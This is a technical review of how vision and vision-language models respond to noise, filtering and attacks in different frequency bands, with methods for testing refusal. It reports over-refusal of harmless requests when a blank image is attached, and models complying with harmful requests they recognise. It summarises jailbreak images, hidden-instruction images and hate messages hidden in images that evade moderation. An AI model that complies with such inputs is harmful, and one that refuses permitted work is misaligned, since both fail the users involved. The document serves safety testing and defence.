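5. Repeat for every frequency with the same $v$, and plot the error rates on a grid with the lowest frequency in the centre.

A row of four pixels needs only three patterns: (½, ½, ½, ½), (½, ½, −½, −½) and (½, −½, ½, −½), with zero, one and two cycles. Take the row 8, 6, 8, 6 and a strength of 2. Adding the first pattern gives 9, 7, 9, 7, and subtracting it gives 7, 5, 7, 5. Adding the third gives 9, 5, 9, 5, and subtracting it gives 7, 7, 7, 7. The sign has to be random because the third pattern doubles the row's contrast with one sign and erases it with the other.

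Yin and colleagues also made heat maps for the layers inside a network. They recorded the average distance between a layer's outputs with and without the noise, rather than the error rate. In a vision-language model, the same method could show whether noise that changes the answer also changes the encoder's output.

A full map of a large model takes a lot of compute. Their ImageNet map covers a 63 by 63 grid of frequencies, or 1,985 distinct patterns once mirror images are removed. Testing each pattern on 200 images would take 397,000 queries. They also used a method that takes less compute, which is to generate random noise, filter it to one band and rescale it to a fixed norm. With eight bands and 200 images, this takes 1,600 queries for each sample of noise.

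### Why the noise needs equal strength at every frequency

If the noise is stronger in one band than in another, a difference in error could come from either the strength or the frequency. Filters have the same problem. The low frequencies hold most of a photograph's energy, so a model may fail without them simply because the filter removed most of the signal.

The problem affects recent work too. In *Cross-Modal Attention Acts as a Frequency Filter*, Bucarelli, Wani and colleagues (2026) applied 78 image corruption variants, including blur, compression and brightness shifts, to the inputs of Qwen3-VL, an open vision-language model. They measured how much each changed the log-probability of the correct answer. In three of four runs, corruptions concentrated at high frequencies changed the log-probability least. For the 8-billion-parameter model on GQA, a set of questions about photographs,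 the average change was 0.20 for high-frequency corruptions, 1.13 for low and 1.50 for middle.

They present this as a challenge to the view that vision models are most vulnerable to high-frequency noise. But they did not equalise the strength of the corruptions across bands, so the high-frequency ones may just have been weaker, and the result doesn't contradict a heat map made at equal strength. The result is still informative about everyday damage to images, since about 76% of their cases were mainly low-frequency and only 4% mainly high-frequency.

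Even with a fixed norm, the strength of the noise at each pixel depends on the image size. Yin and colleagues used a norm of 4 on CIFAR-10 and 15.7 on ImageNet. On a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, a norm of 4 spread over 32 by 32 pixels is a typical change of 0.125 per pixel, while 15.7 spread over 224 by 224 pixels is only 0.07. The ImageNet noise was therefore weaker at each pixel, despite its larger norm.

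If the noise pushes a pixel value below 0 or above 1, the software clips it to that limit, which weakens the noise and spreads some of it into other frequencies. Resizing the image can remove fine noise altogether. A tester should therefore measure the noise again in the image that the encoder receives.

### What the 2019 heat maps showed

On both datasets, the normally trained classifier was highly sensitive to noise at all but the lowest frequencies. The ImageNet classifier labelled about 76% of clean photographs correctly, but noise of norm 15.7 at some frequencies cut its accuracy to below 30%. At norm 24, some patterns cut it to below 10%, although a person could still recognise the content.

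At norm 40, the error was at least 95% over a large area around the centre of the map. Errors this close to 100% hide differences in sensitivity between frequencies, so it's worth trying several norms and choosing one at which the model fails on some images but not most.

These results are for classifiers from 2019 with ordinary training. In the same study, training on noisy images made the classifiers much more robust at high frequencies and slightly less robust at the lowest, so the sensitivity map depends on training as well as architecture.

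The networks in that study's filtering experiments learned from filtered images, so their accuracy shows how much usable information a band contains. A heat map measures how easily noise in a band disrupts a model that learned from ordinary images. These two measurements can differ a lot.

### Adversarial perturbations are not confined to high frequencies

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, optimised to make a model fail. These changes often look like fine noise, and several researchers proposed removing them with JPEG compression, assuming that it discards the high frequencies that contain the perturbation.

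Yin and colleagues tested the assumption by attacking every test image and computing the average spectrum of the changes. For the normally trained classifier, the energy of the changes was spread evenly across all frequencies. Photographs have so little energy at high frequencies that an even spread looks high-frequency by comparison. For a classifier trained to resist attacks, the energy was concentrated at low frequencies, much like the energy in photographs.

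The attack's spectrum depends on the model, because the optimiser uses whichever frequencies the model is sensitive to. The heat map shows that even unoptimised noise causes errors at almost every frequency, so if a defender removes the high frequencies, an attacker can search the rest and will probably find an attack that works.

A model's sensitivity to each band also depends on its training data. In *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021) found that models trained on CIFAR-10 differ sharply from those trained on ImageNet, and that adversarial examples are not inherently high-frequency or low-frequency. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) reports that CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 classifiers were sensitive in both low and high bands, while those for Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet,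 were much more vulnerable at low frequencies.

For CLIP, though, the old assumption is partly right. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Spectral Rectification*, searched within one band at a time for the change that moved CLIP's image features furthest. Low-frequency changes moved them little, especially when no pixel could change by more than 4/255 of the brightness range. A low-frequency attack needed a limit of 16/255 to do the damage that a high-frequency attack did at 2/255, and it left visible wavy artefacts. (They applied the limit before filtering the change to its band, so the strengths that reached the encoder may not have been quite equal.)

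Removing high frequencies is a poor defence for CLIP, although it should therefore make attacks harder to carry out and easier to see. Nie and colleagues compared a plain low-pass filter with other defences. Under AutoAttack, a strong standard attack, with a perturbation limit of 4/255, undefended CLIP had 0% accuracy. With the filter, accuracy was 30.8% on general object photographs, compared with 78.6% without an attack. On datasets that require fine distinctions, such as between pet breeds or car models, it was 8.2%, compared with 68.2%.

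### A detector that uses the energy ratio

If attacks have no fixed place in the spectrum, a detector based on the balance between high and low frequencies should work poorly. Zhong, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *DE-FIVE*, provide a good test, because their detector of malicious images includes exactly this measurement. It computes

$$H = \frac{E_{\text{high}}}{E_{\text{low}}}$$

where $E_{\text{low}}$ is the energy within a radius of 8 around the lowest frequency, and $E_{\text{high}}$ is all the rest. (The full formula adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) A second Fourier feature, spectral entropy, measures how evenly the image's content is spread over frequencies. The detector averages the two. It then combines the average with a third score, which compares the image's features in the vision encoder with those of 32 known malicious images.

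They tested it on two kinds of attack image for LLaVA-1.6, an open vision-language model. Some images contained hidden instructions, and others were optimised to get past the model's refusals. The results below are AUROC scores, which give the chance that the detector ranks a random malicious image above a random benign one, so guessing would score 50%.

| Score used | Hidden instructions | Jailbreak images |
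|---|---|---|
| Energy ratio alone | 66.7% | 65.0% |
| Spectral entropy alone | 83.2% | 84.3% |
| Both Fourier features | 86.5% | 87.3% |
| Encoder features alone | 92.2% | 92.9% |
| All combined | 95.4% | 95.2% |

The energy ratio is weak. The complete detector works well mainly because of the encoder features, and the best results came from giving the Fourier score a weight of only 0.2 for hidden instructions and 0.1 for jailbreaks. Zhong and colleagues chose those weights based on detection results, which probably makes the last line of the table look slightly better than it should. The hidden-instruction test also had only 25 benign images.

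The four-pixel row shows why the ratio is easy to evade. With pixel values of 8, 6, 8, 6, the ratio is 4/196, or 0.020. Adding 0.5 to every pixel changes it to 0.018. Adding an alternating pattern of the same strength (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5) changes it to 0.046, and subtracting that pattern changes it to 0.005. An attack confined to low frequencies therefore barely changes the ratio, while a high-frequency attack can raise or lower it.

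Spectral entropy does better, but an attacker could optimise against it too. The tests used fixed sets of attack images, so the scores don't show how the detector would perform against an attack designed to avoid it. The detector also can't replace refusal, because it looks for tampering and wouldn't flag a harmful photograph that nobody has altered.

### Band tests on CLIP

CLIP labels an image by comparing its features with those of candidate captions. In *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, Chang, Wang and Sun (2025) measured CLIP's sensitivity to each frequency band by gradually replacing that band of one image with the same band of an image from a different class. They left the other bands alone and added no noise. They added up the changes in CLIP's score for the label along the way and divided the total by the distance between the two images in that band.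 The low band was 0 to 25% of the maximum frequency, the middle 25% to 80%, and the high 80% to 100%. Each measurement used 2,000 pairs of images.

Dividing by distance corrects for strength, but less strictly than using a fixed norm does. Two photographs differ far more at low frequencies than at high ones, so the low-frequency path is much longer. If the label score changes sharply at first and then levels off, dividing by this longer distance will make the model look less sensitive to small low-frequency changes than it is.

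They also filtered the images and recorded how much accuracy each band added, starting with the low band. For a pretrained CLIP model with a ResNet-50 encoder, the averages over five datasets were:

| Band | Sensitivity | Accuracy added (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.024 | 41.5 |
| Middle | 0.032 | 11.8 |
| High | 0.051 | 1.7 |

Per unit of change, the model was about twice as sensitive to the high band as to the low one, yet adding the high band barely improved its accuracy. Noise can therefore disrupt a model in a band that contributes little to its accuracy. Results varied widely around these averages. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that are hard for classifiers, the low band alone gave 4.4% accuracy, the middle band added 12.7 points and the high band added 6.8. The order in which the bands were added also explains part of the pattern, since the high band's contribution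 counts only images that the model got wrong with the other two.

This is a useful correction to the 2019 filtering results. A network trained on high frequencies can reach about 50% accuracy with them, but CLIP, which learned from ordinary images, gained little from the highest band when it already had the others. The frequency cutoffs differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

Fine-tuning can change a model's sensitivity map. On CIFAR-10, the ratio of low-band to high-band sensitivity rose from about 0.8 to 1.6 after fine-tuning for ResNet-50, but fell from 1.1 to 0.6 for ResNet-101. The ResNet-101 change is less certain because Chang and colleagues suspect numerical instability in one of their other measurements of that model. A fine-tuned model with a vision transformer, the patch-based design that many vision-language models use, had a ratio of 3.2. A tester should therefore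 map a model both before and after refusal training, because the original map may no longer apply.

*HAFI-VLM* (2026) compares the frequency content of the features in each layer of CLIP, DINOv2 and a vision transformer trained on labelled images. The three encoders had clearly different frequency profiles, and these differences held across six benchmarks. Vision-language models with different encoders therefore need separate maps, even if they share a language model.

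### Band tests on vision-language models

In *Same Answer, Different Representations*, Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) ran three tests of the 2-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL's sensitivity to different frequency bands, using 400 images with multiple-choice questions from the SEED-Bench benchmark. They added random noise, filtered out parts of the spectrum, and ran optimised attacks restricted to one band. They conclude that the model depends on both low and high frequencies. That is plausible, but each test has a weakness that anyone repeating it should fix.

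In the noise test, which used strengths from 1/255 to 16/255, about half of the answers changed whether the noise was low-frequency, high-frequency or unfiltered. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's other results, where rotating the image changed only 12% of the same model's answers and writing a misleading answer on it changed 19%. Running the procedure with zero-strength noise would help explain the figure, since any changed answers would then come from the procedure itself. The paper's formula also doesn't rescale the noise after filtering, so a band with fewer frequencies gets weaker noise.

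For the filtering test, Wani and colleagues recorded the smallest cutoff at which each answer changed. This makes sense for a high-pass filter, which removes more as the cutoff rises. But a low-pass filter removes more as the cutoff falls and leaves almost nothing near zero, so the smallest cutoff that changes the answer will nearly always be very low, however little the model needs fine detail. Low-pass filtering changed answers at smaller cutoffs, which they took as evidence of sensitivity to losing high frequencies, but the result doesn't support that inference. A better threshold for both filters is the mildest setting that changes the answer.

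They also tracked the margin, the gap in log-probability between the model's chosen answer and the runner-up. The margin shrank gradually as they removed more of the spectrum, well before the answer changed. It is therefore a more sensitive measurement than a count of changed answers, and it needs fewer images.

The optimised attacks succeeded on 79% of images when restricted to low frequencies, 82% when restricted to high frequencies and 81% with no restriction. Nie and colleagues, by contrast, found that low-frequency attacks on CLIP are inefficient. The results probably differ because pixel changes here were limited to 8/255, while the difference between bands in CLIP was clearest below 4/255. Once every attack succeeds about 80% of the time, there is little room for a difference to show. Differences between the models could also contribute. Whatever the explanation, a low-pass filter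 would not have removed the low-frequency attacks.

A model's sensitivity depends on the question as well as the image. Bucarelli and colleagues asked the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL the same questions in a short form and in a longer form that added polite instructions to read carefully. The added text reduced the variance of the change in log-probability by 70% to 81%. More detailed questions, such as those asking the colour of an object beside another object, made the model less stable.

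They explain this with the attention map, which shows how strongly the words of the question draw on each patch of the image. They compare the map's frequency spectrum with that of the corruption. The more the two spectra overlap, the more the answer should change. The correlation between overlap and change was positive but modest, between 0.26 and 0.42 in the four main runs.

The two spectra are also on different scales, so a "high" band in one is not the same as a "high" band in the other. The attention map for a GQA image has only 12 by 16 cells, so its finest pattern repeats every two patches, while the finest pattern in the corruption repeats every two pixels. Wording has an effect whether or not this explanation is right, so a sensitivity map depends on the question as well as the model. A tester should keep the wording fixed across bands, then repeat the test with at least one other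 wording.

A model's sensitivity to each band may also depend on the task. Vice, Akhtar and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Reliability of Vision-Language Models Under Adversarial Frequency-Domain Perturbations* that middle-frequency changes altered captions more, while high-frequency changes had more effect on whether a model judged an image to be real. However, they had optimised each kind of change for the task where it had more effect, so the comparison is uneven.

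Converting the bands to cycles across the image makes these results easier to compare. A 224-pixel image can hold at most 112 cycles along one side. The high band begins just above 8 cycles for Zhong and colleagues, at about 90 for Chang and colleagues, and at about 95 for Vice and colleagues. A pattern of 56 cycles is therefore high-frequency in the first study and middle-frequency in the other two.

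### From answers to refusals

A map of changes in a model's multiple-choice answers doesn't show whether its refusals change too. A model might miscount the chairs in a noisy photograph and still refuse a harmful request about it, because the typed words alone are enough to trigger the refusal. It might also describe a noisy image accurately but comply with a request that it would refuse if the image were clean.

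The same procedure works for refusal if the tester measures a different outcome in step 4. For each band, the tester records the refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests and plots the harm gap $\Delta(b)$ instead of the error rate. The tester should also plot the error rate on ordinary questions, using the same images and noise, for comparison. If both measures get worse in the same band, the model may be unable to detect the content. If the harm gap falls in a band where answers stay accurate, refusal training may not have covered that band.

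## Checking that a model can read harmful content in each band

A model can't refuse a request because of a harmful image unless it detects what makes the image harmful. If a filter makes a hate symbol unreadable to the model, the model will describe whatever else is in the picture, and its answer can't be used to judge its refusal training. More refusal training wouldn't fix this. If the model's features for the harmful picture are almost the same as for a harmless picture of the same scene, training it to refuse the harmful one also trains it to refuse the harmless one. Fixing a gap in perception requires a better encoder or a processing step that makes the content visible to the model.

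### Refusal among the images a model recognises

Suppose a tester prepares 100 harmful images in two versions, one altered in band A and one in band B, and pairs each with a question that would be harmless without the image.

| | Band A | Band B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful images identified | 20 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Identified images refused | 18 | 45 |
| Unidentified images refused | 0 | 0 |
| Refusal among all images | 18% | 45% |
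| Refusal among identified images | 90% | 50% |

Band A has the lower overall refusal rate because the model often fails to identify the harmful content there. It refuses nearly everything it does identify. The refusal gap is in band B, where the model identifies nearly all the harmful content but answers half of it.

In general, if $p(b)$ is the share of harmful images the model identifies in band $b$, $q(b)$ the share of those it refuses, and $u(b)$ the share it refuses among the rest, then

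$$r_{\text{harmful}}(b) = p(b)\,q(b) + (1 - p(b))\,u(b)$$

The example sets $u$ to zero, which is realistic only if the typed question is harmless. In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026), five of ten models refused over 90% of openly harmful questions whether the image was harmful, blank or missing. With questions like these, a model could have a high refusal rate in a band where it can't read anything in the image.

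The 90% refusal rate in band A is also uncertain because it comes from only 20 images, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 70% to 97%. Those 20 may also be the most flagrant of the 100, so the tester should compare the bands on images that the model identified in both. If the model refused 17 of the same 20 in band B, the refusal rates would be 90% in band A and 85% in band B. The model would still be answering 45 harmful images it had identified in band B, but there would be little evidence that the frequency band was the cause.

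### Messages hidden in coarse structure

A model and a person can see different things in some images. In one well-known example, the fine detail shows a crowd in a city street, while the broad areas of light and dark form a word that can be read from a distance.

In *Hate in Plain Sight*, Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025) made such pictures with an image generator and ControlNet, an added network that makes the scene follow a given shape. They combined 62 hate messages (23 slurs or phrases and 39 images of symbols) with 30 ordinary scenes. Three annotators could read the message in 1,571 of the 1,860 results. In 540 of those, they could read it only after blurring the picture, zooming out or using a similar aid.

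Qu and colleagues then tested six moderation classifiers and nine vision-language models. The best classifier, Q16, flagged 20.9% of the images with hidden slurs and 24.5% of those with hidden symbols. No vision-language model flagged more than 10.2% of either. The researchers also tested the plain messages, with no scene around them, and 260 pictures that hid a harmless digit. The table gives the share of each that three of the models flagged as hateful.

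| Model | Plain hate symbols | Hidden hate symbols | Hidden digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q16 | 84.6% | 24.5% | 17% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 3.2% | 3% |
| Gemini 2 | 89.7% | 4.3% | 0% |

GPT-4o flagged hidden hate symbols about as often as the hidden digits used as controls, so it hardly distinguished between them. Much of Q16's 24.5% may come from a tendency to flag this style of picture. GPT-4o's perfect score on plain symbols is partly circular because Qu and colleagues used GPT-4o to choose the messages, but Gemini 2, which was not used for this, still recognised most of them.

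Some classifiers miss so many plain messages that their results on hidden ones can't show whether they perceive them. OpenAI's Omni flagged only 2.6% of the plain symbols, so it would have missed nearly all the hidden ones even if it could see them perfectly.

Two further results suggest that the vision-language models' main problem is perception. When asked to name the hidden content, none of them named more than 9.5% of the digits, which they had no reason to refuse. When Qu and colleagues blurred the pictures and then raised the contrast by evening out the spread of brightness, the share flagged rose from 3% to 70% for GPT-4o and from 21% to 82% for Q16. The models and their safety training did not change. When GPT-4o was instead told to go through the blurring and contrast steps itself, with the picture unchanged, it flagged less than 1%.

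A model that can't read a hidden message can't follow it as an instruction, so failing to read it matters most when the model moderates images that people will see.

### Where the message gets lost

Qu and colleagues attribute the failure to the vision encoder. They found that CLIP's features for these images clustered by scene, regardless of the hidden message, and matched the description of the scene better than the message. They suggest that CLIP learned this from captions, which mostly describe a picture's most obvious content. Retraining all of CLIP on hidden-message images raised one classifier's accuracy from 63.7% to 93.8%, so the encoder's design isn't the obstacle.

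The encoder doesn't discard the message completely, though. Chen and Soydaner (*Now You See the Hate*, 2026) left CLIP unchanged and trained small networks on its features to match each image against a library of known messages. Given only the original picture, the networks reached a balanced accuracy of 79.5%. Balanced accuracy averages the share of hateful images flagged and the share of harmless ones accepted, so guessing scores 50%. Unless the hateful and harmless pictures differed in some other way, the features contained traces of the message that the vision-language models failed to use.

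The full method makes seven versions of each picture, including a high-contrast one, an edge map and a low-pass one, and learns how much weight to give each. It reached 93.2% on held-out images. Of 1,170 test images, it missed 41 hateful ones and wrongly flagged 17 harmless ones. It gave the low-pass version more weight when the message was faint, but no single fixed filter scored above about 60%. Filters revealed more of the hidden messages, but they also caused false alarms. The 70% that GPT-4o reached after blurring counts only hateful images, so it also needs to be checked for false alarms.

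Chen and Soydaner conclude that the main difficulty is accessing the message rather than understanding it. Their method works only for messages in its library and does worse on unfamiliar families of symbols.

Tu, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined the frequencies directly in *SMSP*, using harmless letters, digits and Chinese characters. GPT-5.2 read 89.1% of them on a white background but 3.3% when they were hidden in realistic scenes. People read 99% of the hidden ones, usually by squinting or moving back, but only 60% of hidden characters when given one second per picture. The characters were mainly in the low frequencies, while the scenes added energy in the middle and high ones. As Tu and colleagues removed the high frequencies but kept the low ones, CLIP's attention moved back towards the characters. Accuracy also recovered in the two full models they tested this way, Qwen3-VL-8B and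 Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The models can read coarse shapes, but fine detail interferes with this. Qwen3-VL-8B read 87.1% of large characters on a white background and 2.4% of large characters hidden in scenes. Hidden-message images test whether a model can read the low band while the high band is full of distracting detail. A low-pass filter removes that detail, so a model could fail on every hidden message and still read low-pass filtered photographs well. A tester therefore has to measure recognition on the same altered images used to measure refusal.

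Whether a model can read hidden characters depends on their size as well as on clutter in the image. Tu and colleagues gave Qwen3-VL-8B the original picture and three shrunken copies, each low-pass filtered to a different degree. Its accuracy on hidden characters rose from 13.0% to 84.0%. For large characters, accuracy was 77.2% with the full method, 31.8% without the filtering and 42.8% without the shrinking.

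In *ControlTrace*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to reconstruct the hidden greyscale shape that had guided the image generator, then showed the reconstruction to Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The model named 60.2% of hidden objects and animals, compared with 6.3% from the original pictures. Since the vision-language model was unchanged, most of its failures on the originals must have come from not seeing the shape clearly. The recovery network is less useful as a general defence, because accuracy fell to 4.8% on pictures made using a different control network, while Tu and colleagues' filtering method reached 22.6%.

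### Text and charts need fine detail

Other harmful content depends on the high frequencies. In *The Hidden Evolution of Disguised Visual Context inside the VLM*, Suharitdamrong, Alex and colleagues (2026) used a low-pass filter to remove only the highest frequencies from image tokens inside the language model, one group of layers at a time. Frequency here means how fast the tokens' values change across the image.

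The filter mainly hurt the models' ability to read text and charts, and had little effect on their answers to general knowledge questions. The damage was greatest in models that put image tokens in the same input sequence as the text, and much smaller in models that feed image information separately into each layer. The first group also held more high-frequency content before filtering, so the filter had more to remove.

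The experiment didn't test refusal, but it suggests that removing detail from an image could make a screenshot of weapon-making instructions unreadable while leaving a photograph of the weapon recognizable. A tester who averages recognition rates over both could mistake unreadable text for a refusal gap. Testers should therefore measure recognition separately for written text, symbols and objects in each band.

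### When a model recognises the content and still answers

Studies of unfiltered inputs show that models often recognize harmful content but don't refuse. In *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* (2026), three models judged unsafe images to be safe in 78 cases, and in 61 of those they correctly answered a question about the hazard. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* reports results for VisionReasoner-7B, a model that writes out its reasoning. On one set of harmful requests to mark something in an image, the model reasoned in favor of refusal 64.5% of the time but marked a target in over 99% of cases.

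In *V-DEAL*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested six models on harmful videos. The models labelled the main features of the videos with 81% to 96% accuracy. When a harmful video came with a harmless-looking question on the same topic, 48.3% of the answers were harmful and 14.2% were refusals. With an openly harmful question, 35.8% were harmful and 53.1% were refusals. A tester should record recognition and refusal for each item, because average labelling accuracy doesn't establish that a model understood the particular videos that led to its harmful answers.

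A model can also name an object without understanding the danger. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* describes a robot task that involved pouring Clorox and ammonia. The model Fable read both labels in 21 of 22 trials and attempted the task in 18 of those 21. The paper classes this as a reasoning failure because the model identified the products but did not infer what would happen. Perception failures were more common than reasoning failures across the robot trials. When an image's harm depends on a consequence, a tester needs to ask a second question, such as what would happen if someone mixed the two products.

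These studies show that a model can recognize harmful content and still fail to refuse it. None of them sorted inputs by frequency band, so they don't show whether this happens more in one band than another.

### How to run the recognition test

1. Use the exact images from the refusal test, with the same size and the same order of image and text. Even a blank image can shift a model's refusal threshold, so the set-up should not differ between the tests.
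2. Start a new conversation for each image and ask an open question, such as "What do you see in this image?" In another new conversation, ask a more specific question about the harmful part.
3. Include harmless content of the same kind and size in the same band, as well as images with nothing to find. Allow the model to answer "none".
4. Decide in advance what counts as identifying the content, score one answer per question, and check a sample of the scores by hand.
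5. Record each answer as a correct identification, a failure to identify or a refusal. Then calculate the refusal rate in the main test separately for identified and unidentified images.

The wording of the prompt can change the results a lot. In their main prompt, Liu and colleagues told the model that a hidden object or animal was present. When they also allowed it to answer "none", the score for Tu and colleagues' method on the faintest shapes fell from 12.7% to 3.9%. Models also guess. Replacing hidden words with anagrams cut accuracy by 23 to 35 percentage points, although the new arrangement of letters may explain some of the drop.

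Counting several attempts as a success if any one of them is right can also inflate recognition rates. When Liu and colleagues asked about seven versions of each picture, at least one answer was right for 45.1% of hidden objects and animals, but the most common answer was right for only 19.4%.

A model that refuses in the recognition test may still have seen the content. In one case from *DUAL-Bench*, most models refused to describe a picture that contained a request for sexual content. With Tu and colleagues' filtered copies, GPT-5.2 identified 69.1% of harmless hidden patterns but only 27.0% of hateful ones, while Gemini 2.5 Pro identified 80.3% and 70.2%. GPT-5.2 may have declined to name the hateful symbols, or it may have found them harder to read. Testing harmless symbols of similar complexity would help distinguish the two explanations.

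Asking about the content can also change whether the model refuses. Zhang, Fu and colleagues added a prompt that made the models reason about harmful visual elements before responding. Harmful answers to the harmless-looking questions fell from 48.3% to 0.8%. A recognition question in the same conversation as the request could have a similar effect and hide the gap the tester is looking for.

Separate conversations prevent that, but a specific question may still lead the model to detect something it would have missed while answering the original request. The open question gives a better estimate of what the model detects unprompted, and the specific question shows what it can detect when told where to look. If a model identifies the content only in response to the specific question, the tester should report those images separately, because refusal training might train the model to look for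 such content.

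## Measuring refusal when an image is attached

The refusal rate on harmful requests alone doesn't show how a change to an image has affected a model, even if the model still recognises the content. *MMAligner* (2026) reports that refusal of unsafe requests fell by 26% for GPT-5.4-mini and 22% for Gemini-3-Flash when the requests included images. Its checks suggest that the models hadn't simply missed the harmful meaning. They may have become worse at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones, or less likely to refuse any request. A tester also needs the refusal rate on harmless requests to find out which.

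### Separation and threshold

Signal detection theory, a standard way to analyse yes-or-no decisions, converts the two refusal rates into two numbers that are more useful. The analysis assumes that each request gives the model some amount of evidence of risk, and that the model refuses when this amount exceeds a threshold. It also assumes that the amount follows a bell curve for both harmful and harmless requests, with the same spread but a higher average for harmful ones.

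Measure the evidence in units of that spread, with zero midway between the two averages. If the averages are $d'$ apart and the threshold is at $c$, the model refuses these shares of harmful and harmless requests:

$$H = \Phi\left(\tfrac{d'}{2} - c\right), \qquad F = \Phi\left(-\tfrac{d'}{2} - c\right)$$

$\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$. Writing $z$ for its inverse and solving for the two unknowns gives

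$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\frac{z(H) + z(F)}{2}$$

The separation $d'$ measures how well refusals distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. A lower refusal threshold $c$ means more refusals.

For example, a model that refuses 84% of harmful requests and 16% of harmless ones has $z$ values of about 1 and −1, so $d' = 2$ and $c = 0$. If it becomes stricter and refuses 98% and 50%, the $z$ values are about 2 and 0, so $d'$ is still 2 but $c$ is −1. The harm gap has fallen from 68 to 48 percentage points, although the model distinguishes the requests as well as before. A smaller harm gap in one frequency band is therefore a reason to investigate, but not proof that refusal training has failed to cover the band.

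The formulas don't work for refusal rates of 0% or 100%, where $z$ is infinite. The usual fix, the log-linear correction, adds 0.5 to the number of refusals and 1 to the number of requests. A model that refuses every harmful request then gets a $z(H)$ of 2.58 with 100 requests and 3.17 with 655. Near the extremes, the result depends partly on the size of the test set, so every band needs the same number of requests.

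A model's threshold often changes much more than its separation. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) gave 13 models the same text requests under different system prompts. The average threshold was 0.55 under prompts that favoured direct answers and 0.30 under prompts that favoured refusal, and all 13 models shifted in this direction. Effects on separation were smaller and less consistent. They counted any reply other than a refusal, even an offer of safe help, as a failure to refuse, so their separation scores probably understate how well some models handled harmful requests.

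The distinction affects what a developer should do next. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, studied how models decide whether to use a tool. They shifted the threshold by changing the models' internal activations, then trained models to reproduce the shift, without a significant change in separation. If refusal works the same way, a developer could correct a misplaced threshold without collecting new harmful images for every frequency band.

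### What a blank image does to refusal

*A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* applies this analysis to 17 open models. Five of them have a reasoning mode that can be turned on or off, which makes 22 settings. The researchers used 655 harmful requests and 1,319 harmless ones that sound risky, such as asking how to create a convincing online persona for a harmless prank. No request mentioned an image. They sent each request in five ways: alone, with a plain white image, with one fixed photograph, with one of 20 everyday photographs, and with a long neutral passage of text in place of an image.

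Qwen3-VL-2B had one of the largest of the 17 clear shifts with the blank image (10 settings became stricter and 7 looser):

| | Text only | Blank image |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused ($H$) | 90.1% | 96.8% |
| Harmless requests refused ($F$) | 40.0% | 74.1% |
| Separation ($d'$) | 1.54 | 1.21 |
| Threshold ($c$) | −0.52 | −1.25 |
| Harm gap | 50 points | 23 points |

With the blank image attached, the model refuses more of both the harmful and the harmless requests, and separates the two sets slightly less well. Someone who tested only the harmful requests would wrongly conclude that the image had made the model safer. If only the threshold had moved, the model would have refused 97.8% of the harmful requests and 68.4% of the harmless ones, a harm gap of 29 points. So about three quarters of the fall in the harm gap comes from the threshold, and the rest from the lower separation.

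By contrast, one version of LLaVA-1.5 refused less often with the blank image. Its refusals fell from 61.8% to 29.3% on harmful requests and from 20.9% to 4.8% on harmless ones, while its separation hardly changed.

The two request sets clearly changed in 14 settings, and in all 14 they moved in the same direction. But a change in the refusal threshold doesn't fully explain the results, because separation between the sets also fell clearly in 8 settings and rose in 3. It showed no clear change in the other 11.

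These results don't seem to depend on the judge. A second judge model agreed with the main one on 95.3% of 85,927 answers and found clear shifts in 18 settings. When the researchers repeated the experiment in 15 settings with clear shifts, the shift changed by 0.05 or less in 14 of them.

The single photograph had nearly the same effect as the blank image, with a correlation of 0.97 between the two shifts across the 22 settings. For the 20 photographs, the correlation was 0.93. Changing the size or number of blank images never reversed the direction of a clear shift. Kimi-VL-A3B-Instruct was one of the exceptions to the general pattern, shifting by 0.64 towards refusal with the blank image but only 0.12 with the varied photographs.

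An image adds hundreds or thousands of tokens, and the longer input could have explained the shift, so the researchers also tested neutral text with the same number of tokens as the image. In 11 of the 15 settings with a clear shift, this text moved the threshold far less than the image did, or moved it in the opposite direction. In the other four, it moved the threshold about as far as the image or further, so input length may explain the shift there.

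### Why some models become stricter

The blank-image experiments don't explain why some models become stricter and others looser. In earlier work, *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*, Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to recognise unsafe text requests from the internal states of LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4. When they replaced written descriptions of images with the images themselves, the classifier labelled about 70% of the unsafe requests as safe. They concluded that attaching an image leads the model to represent a request as safer than it is. This fits the LLaVA-1.5 result above, but not the ten settings that became stricter.

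Safety training with images may partly explain why these results differ. The LLaVA-1.5 version that became looser shifted by 0.85 away from refusal. Another version, trained with image safety examples from the VLGuard dataset, shifted by 0.48 towards refusal.

Ding, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Bottlenecks in Safety Fine-Tuning of Vision Language Models*, tested two other models after VLGuard fine-tuning. Qwen2-VL-7B refused 17.6% of harmless requests given as text, 32.6% with the related image and 42.2% with a white image. They suggest that the fine-tuning made the model overcautious about images because most of VLGuard's unsafe examples are answered with simple refusals. "Refuse if there is an image" would be a very coarse rule, and spectral bias makes such rules easy to learn. However, they report no white-image result from before the fine-tuning, so it isn't certain that the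 fine-tuning caused the higher refusal rate with a white image.

### Where the image acts inside the model

Language models process tokens from left to right, so an image placed after a request can't affect how the model processes the request. The threshold still shifted clearly in 14 of the 19 settings where the image came second. In those 14, the image must have affected the later steps that lead to the answer.

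The researchers then blocked every later token from drawing on the image tokens. With text only, MiMo-VL refused 93.9% of harmful requests. Attaching the blank image lowered this to 67.9%, and blocking access to the image raised it to 96.0%. Blocking also removed all or part of the shift in three other models, and the result for a fifth model was unclear.

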